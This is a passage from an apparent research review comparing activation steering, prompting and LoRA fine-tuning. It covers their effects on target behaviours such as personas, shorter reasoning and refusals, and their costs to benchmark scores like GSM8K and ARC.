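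The averages also do not cover exactly the same runs. The capability scores include the runs steered toward truthfulness, but the behavior average excludes them because TruthfulQA uses a different scale.

LoRA caused surprisingly large drops in GSM8K scores, from 75.2% to 29.0% for Llama and from 79.0% to 35.5% for Gemma. By contrast, Ibrahim and colleagues' warmth training with LoRA mostly left GSM8K scores unchanged, and Su and colleagues' malicious characters caused almost no loss on MMLU.

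Part of the reason may be that the adapters covered only the matrices that produce queries and keys. Their rank of 16 and α of 32 were ordinary settings. Within each layer, such an adapter can change how the model distributes its attention, but it cannot directly change the information that attention passes on or what the feed-forward layers compute. LoRA therefore had to produce the behavior by redirecting attention, the same mechanism that made plain steering damaging. Thinking Machines also found that adapters confined to attention matrices learn less well than adapters that include the feed-forward layers.

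The training data may have contributed too. In the sample-size experiment on TruthfulQA, LoRA was trained on as many examples as the steering methods used to build their vectors, and its capability fell steadily as that number grew. *Don't Lose Focus* describes the data as small contrastive datasets but does not report the format of LoRA's training answers, the learning rate or the number of epochs. If the answers were single letters, as in the usual CAA data, the model might have learned to reply with a letter instead of solving the problem. This would fit LoRA's weak effect on free writing, but it would not easily explain Llama's fall from 66.3% to 38.5% on ARC-Challenge, where a letter is often enough. An overly high learning rate could lower all the scores.

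SKOP had another advantage, because its 4,000 general examples included 1,000 from GSM8K, one of the capability tests. LoRA's training included none of these examples. A fairer experiment would mix them into LoRA's training as replay, adapt all the large matrices, tune the learning rate, and scale the finished adapter to match SKOP's behavior score. LoRA might still lose, but the 21-point margin in Llama is weak evidence of how a well-trained adapter would do.

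### Prompting and steering on practical tasks

A developer who wants a captain's voice can also ask for one in the prompt. *RealControlBench* (Cai, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compared prompting with six steering methods, including CAA, on Qwen3-8B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B, but did not test fine-tuning.

Prompting was better than steering at enforcing simple rules about a response, such as writing in lowercase or using a single sentence. It succeeded 90% to 96% of the time, depending on the model, while the best steering method for each model succeeded 28% to 39% of the time. No steering method ever made a model end its response with a specified sentence. A fixed vector pushes every token in the same direction, so it is poorly suited to a rule that applies only at the end.

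The effect on general capabilities is clearer when the target behavior is shorter reasoning. In Llama, prompting shortened reasoning by 29.6% and lowered accuracy on mathematics from 50.6% to 47.2%. The most effective steering method shortened it by only 22.8% but lowered accuracy further, to 33.8%. In Qwen, prompting shortened reasoning by 41.5% and lowered accuracy by 3.6 points. The steering methods hardly affected Qwen's accuracy, but only because they changed the length of its reasoning by no more than about 3%.

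Two methods can match on one measure of behavior and still differ later in the same task. In a test of tool use, Qwen had to decide whether to call a tool, ask for missing information or decline. It decided correctly 42.0% of the time with one steering method and 40.5% with prompting. But once the conversation supplied whatever had been missing, the steered model completed the task in 16.3% of cases and the prompted model in 24.5%.

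### Which method costs less for a given behavior

No experiment here matches steering and a well-tuned LoRA adapter on the strength of the behavior in free writing and then tests a broad range of skills. Xu and colleagues come closest to matching the behavior, since some of their pairs have nearly equal concept ratings, but they did not test general skills. *Don't Lose Focus* tested general skills and matched the behavior closely, but only between versions of steering. It did not match the behavior when comparing steering with LoRA, but SKOP did better than the LoRA adapter on both measures, so the result is still informative about that one adapter.

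The choice between steering and fine-tuning probably matters little for weak behaviors. Utility stayed near its peak at small multipliers for every method Xu and colleagues tried, and Raj found many steering strengths that kept losses within three points on the protected tests. A trained vector and a small adapter also seem to cause about the same loss when used to work a concept into an answer.

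Plain steering toward strong power-seeking or wealth-seeking causes a large loss of general capabilities, and SKOP causes the smallest loss of any method in these tests. It is unknown whether SKOP would do as well for a warm tone or a sea captain persona. LoRA has the better record on tone, judging by Ibrahim and colleagues' warm models, although those models made more factual errors.

LoRA also looks better for refusals. Training a rank-1 adapter produced refusals with little loss of reasoning, whereas Raj's refusal vectors failed to increase refusal in free writing. These results justify trying LoRA first, but they come from different models and tests, so they can't be used to estimate how many points it would preserve.
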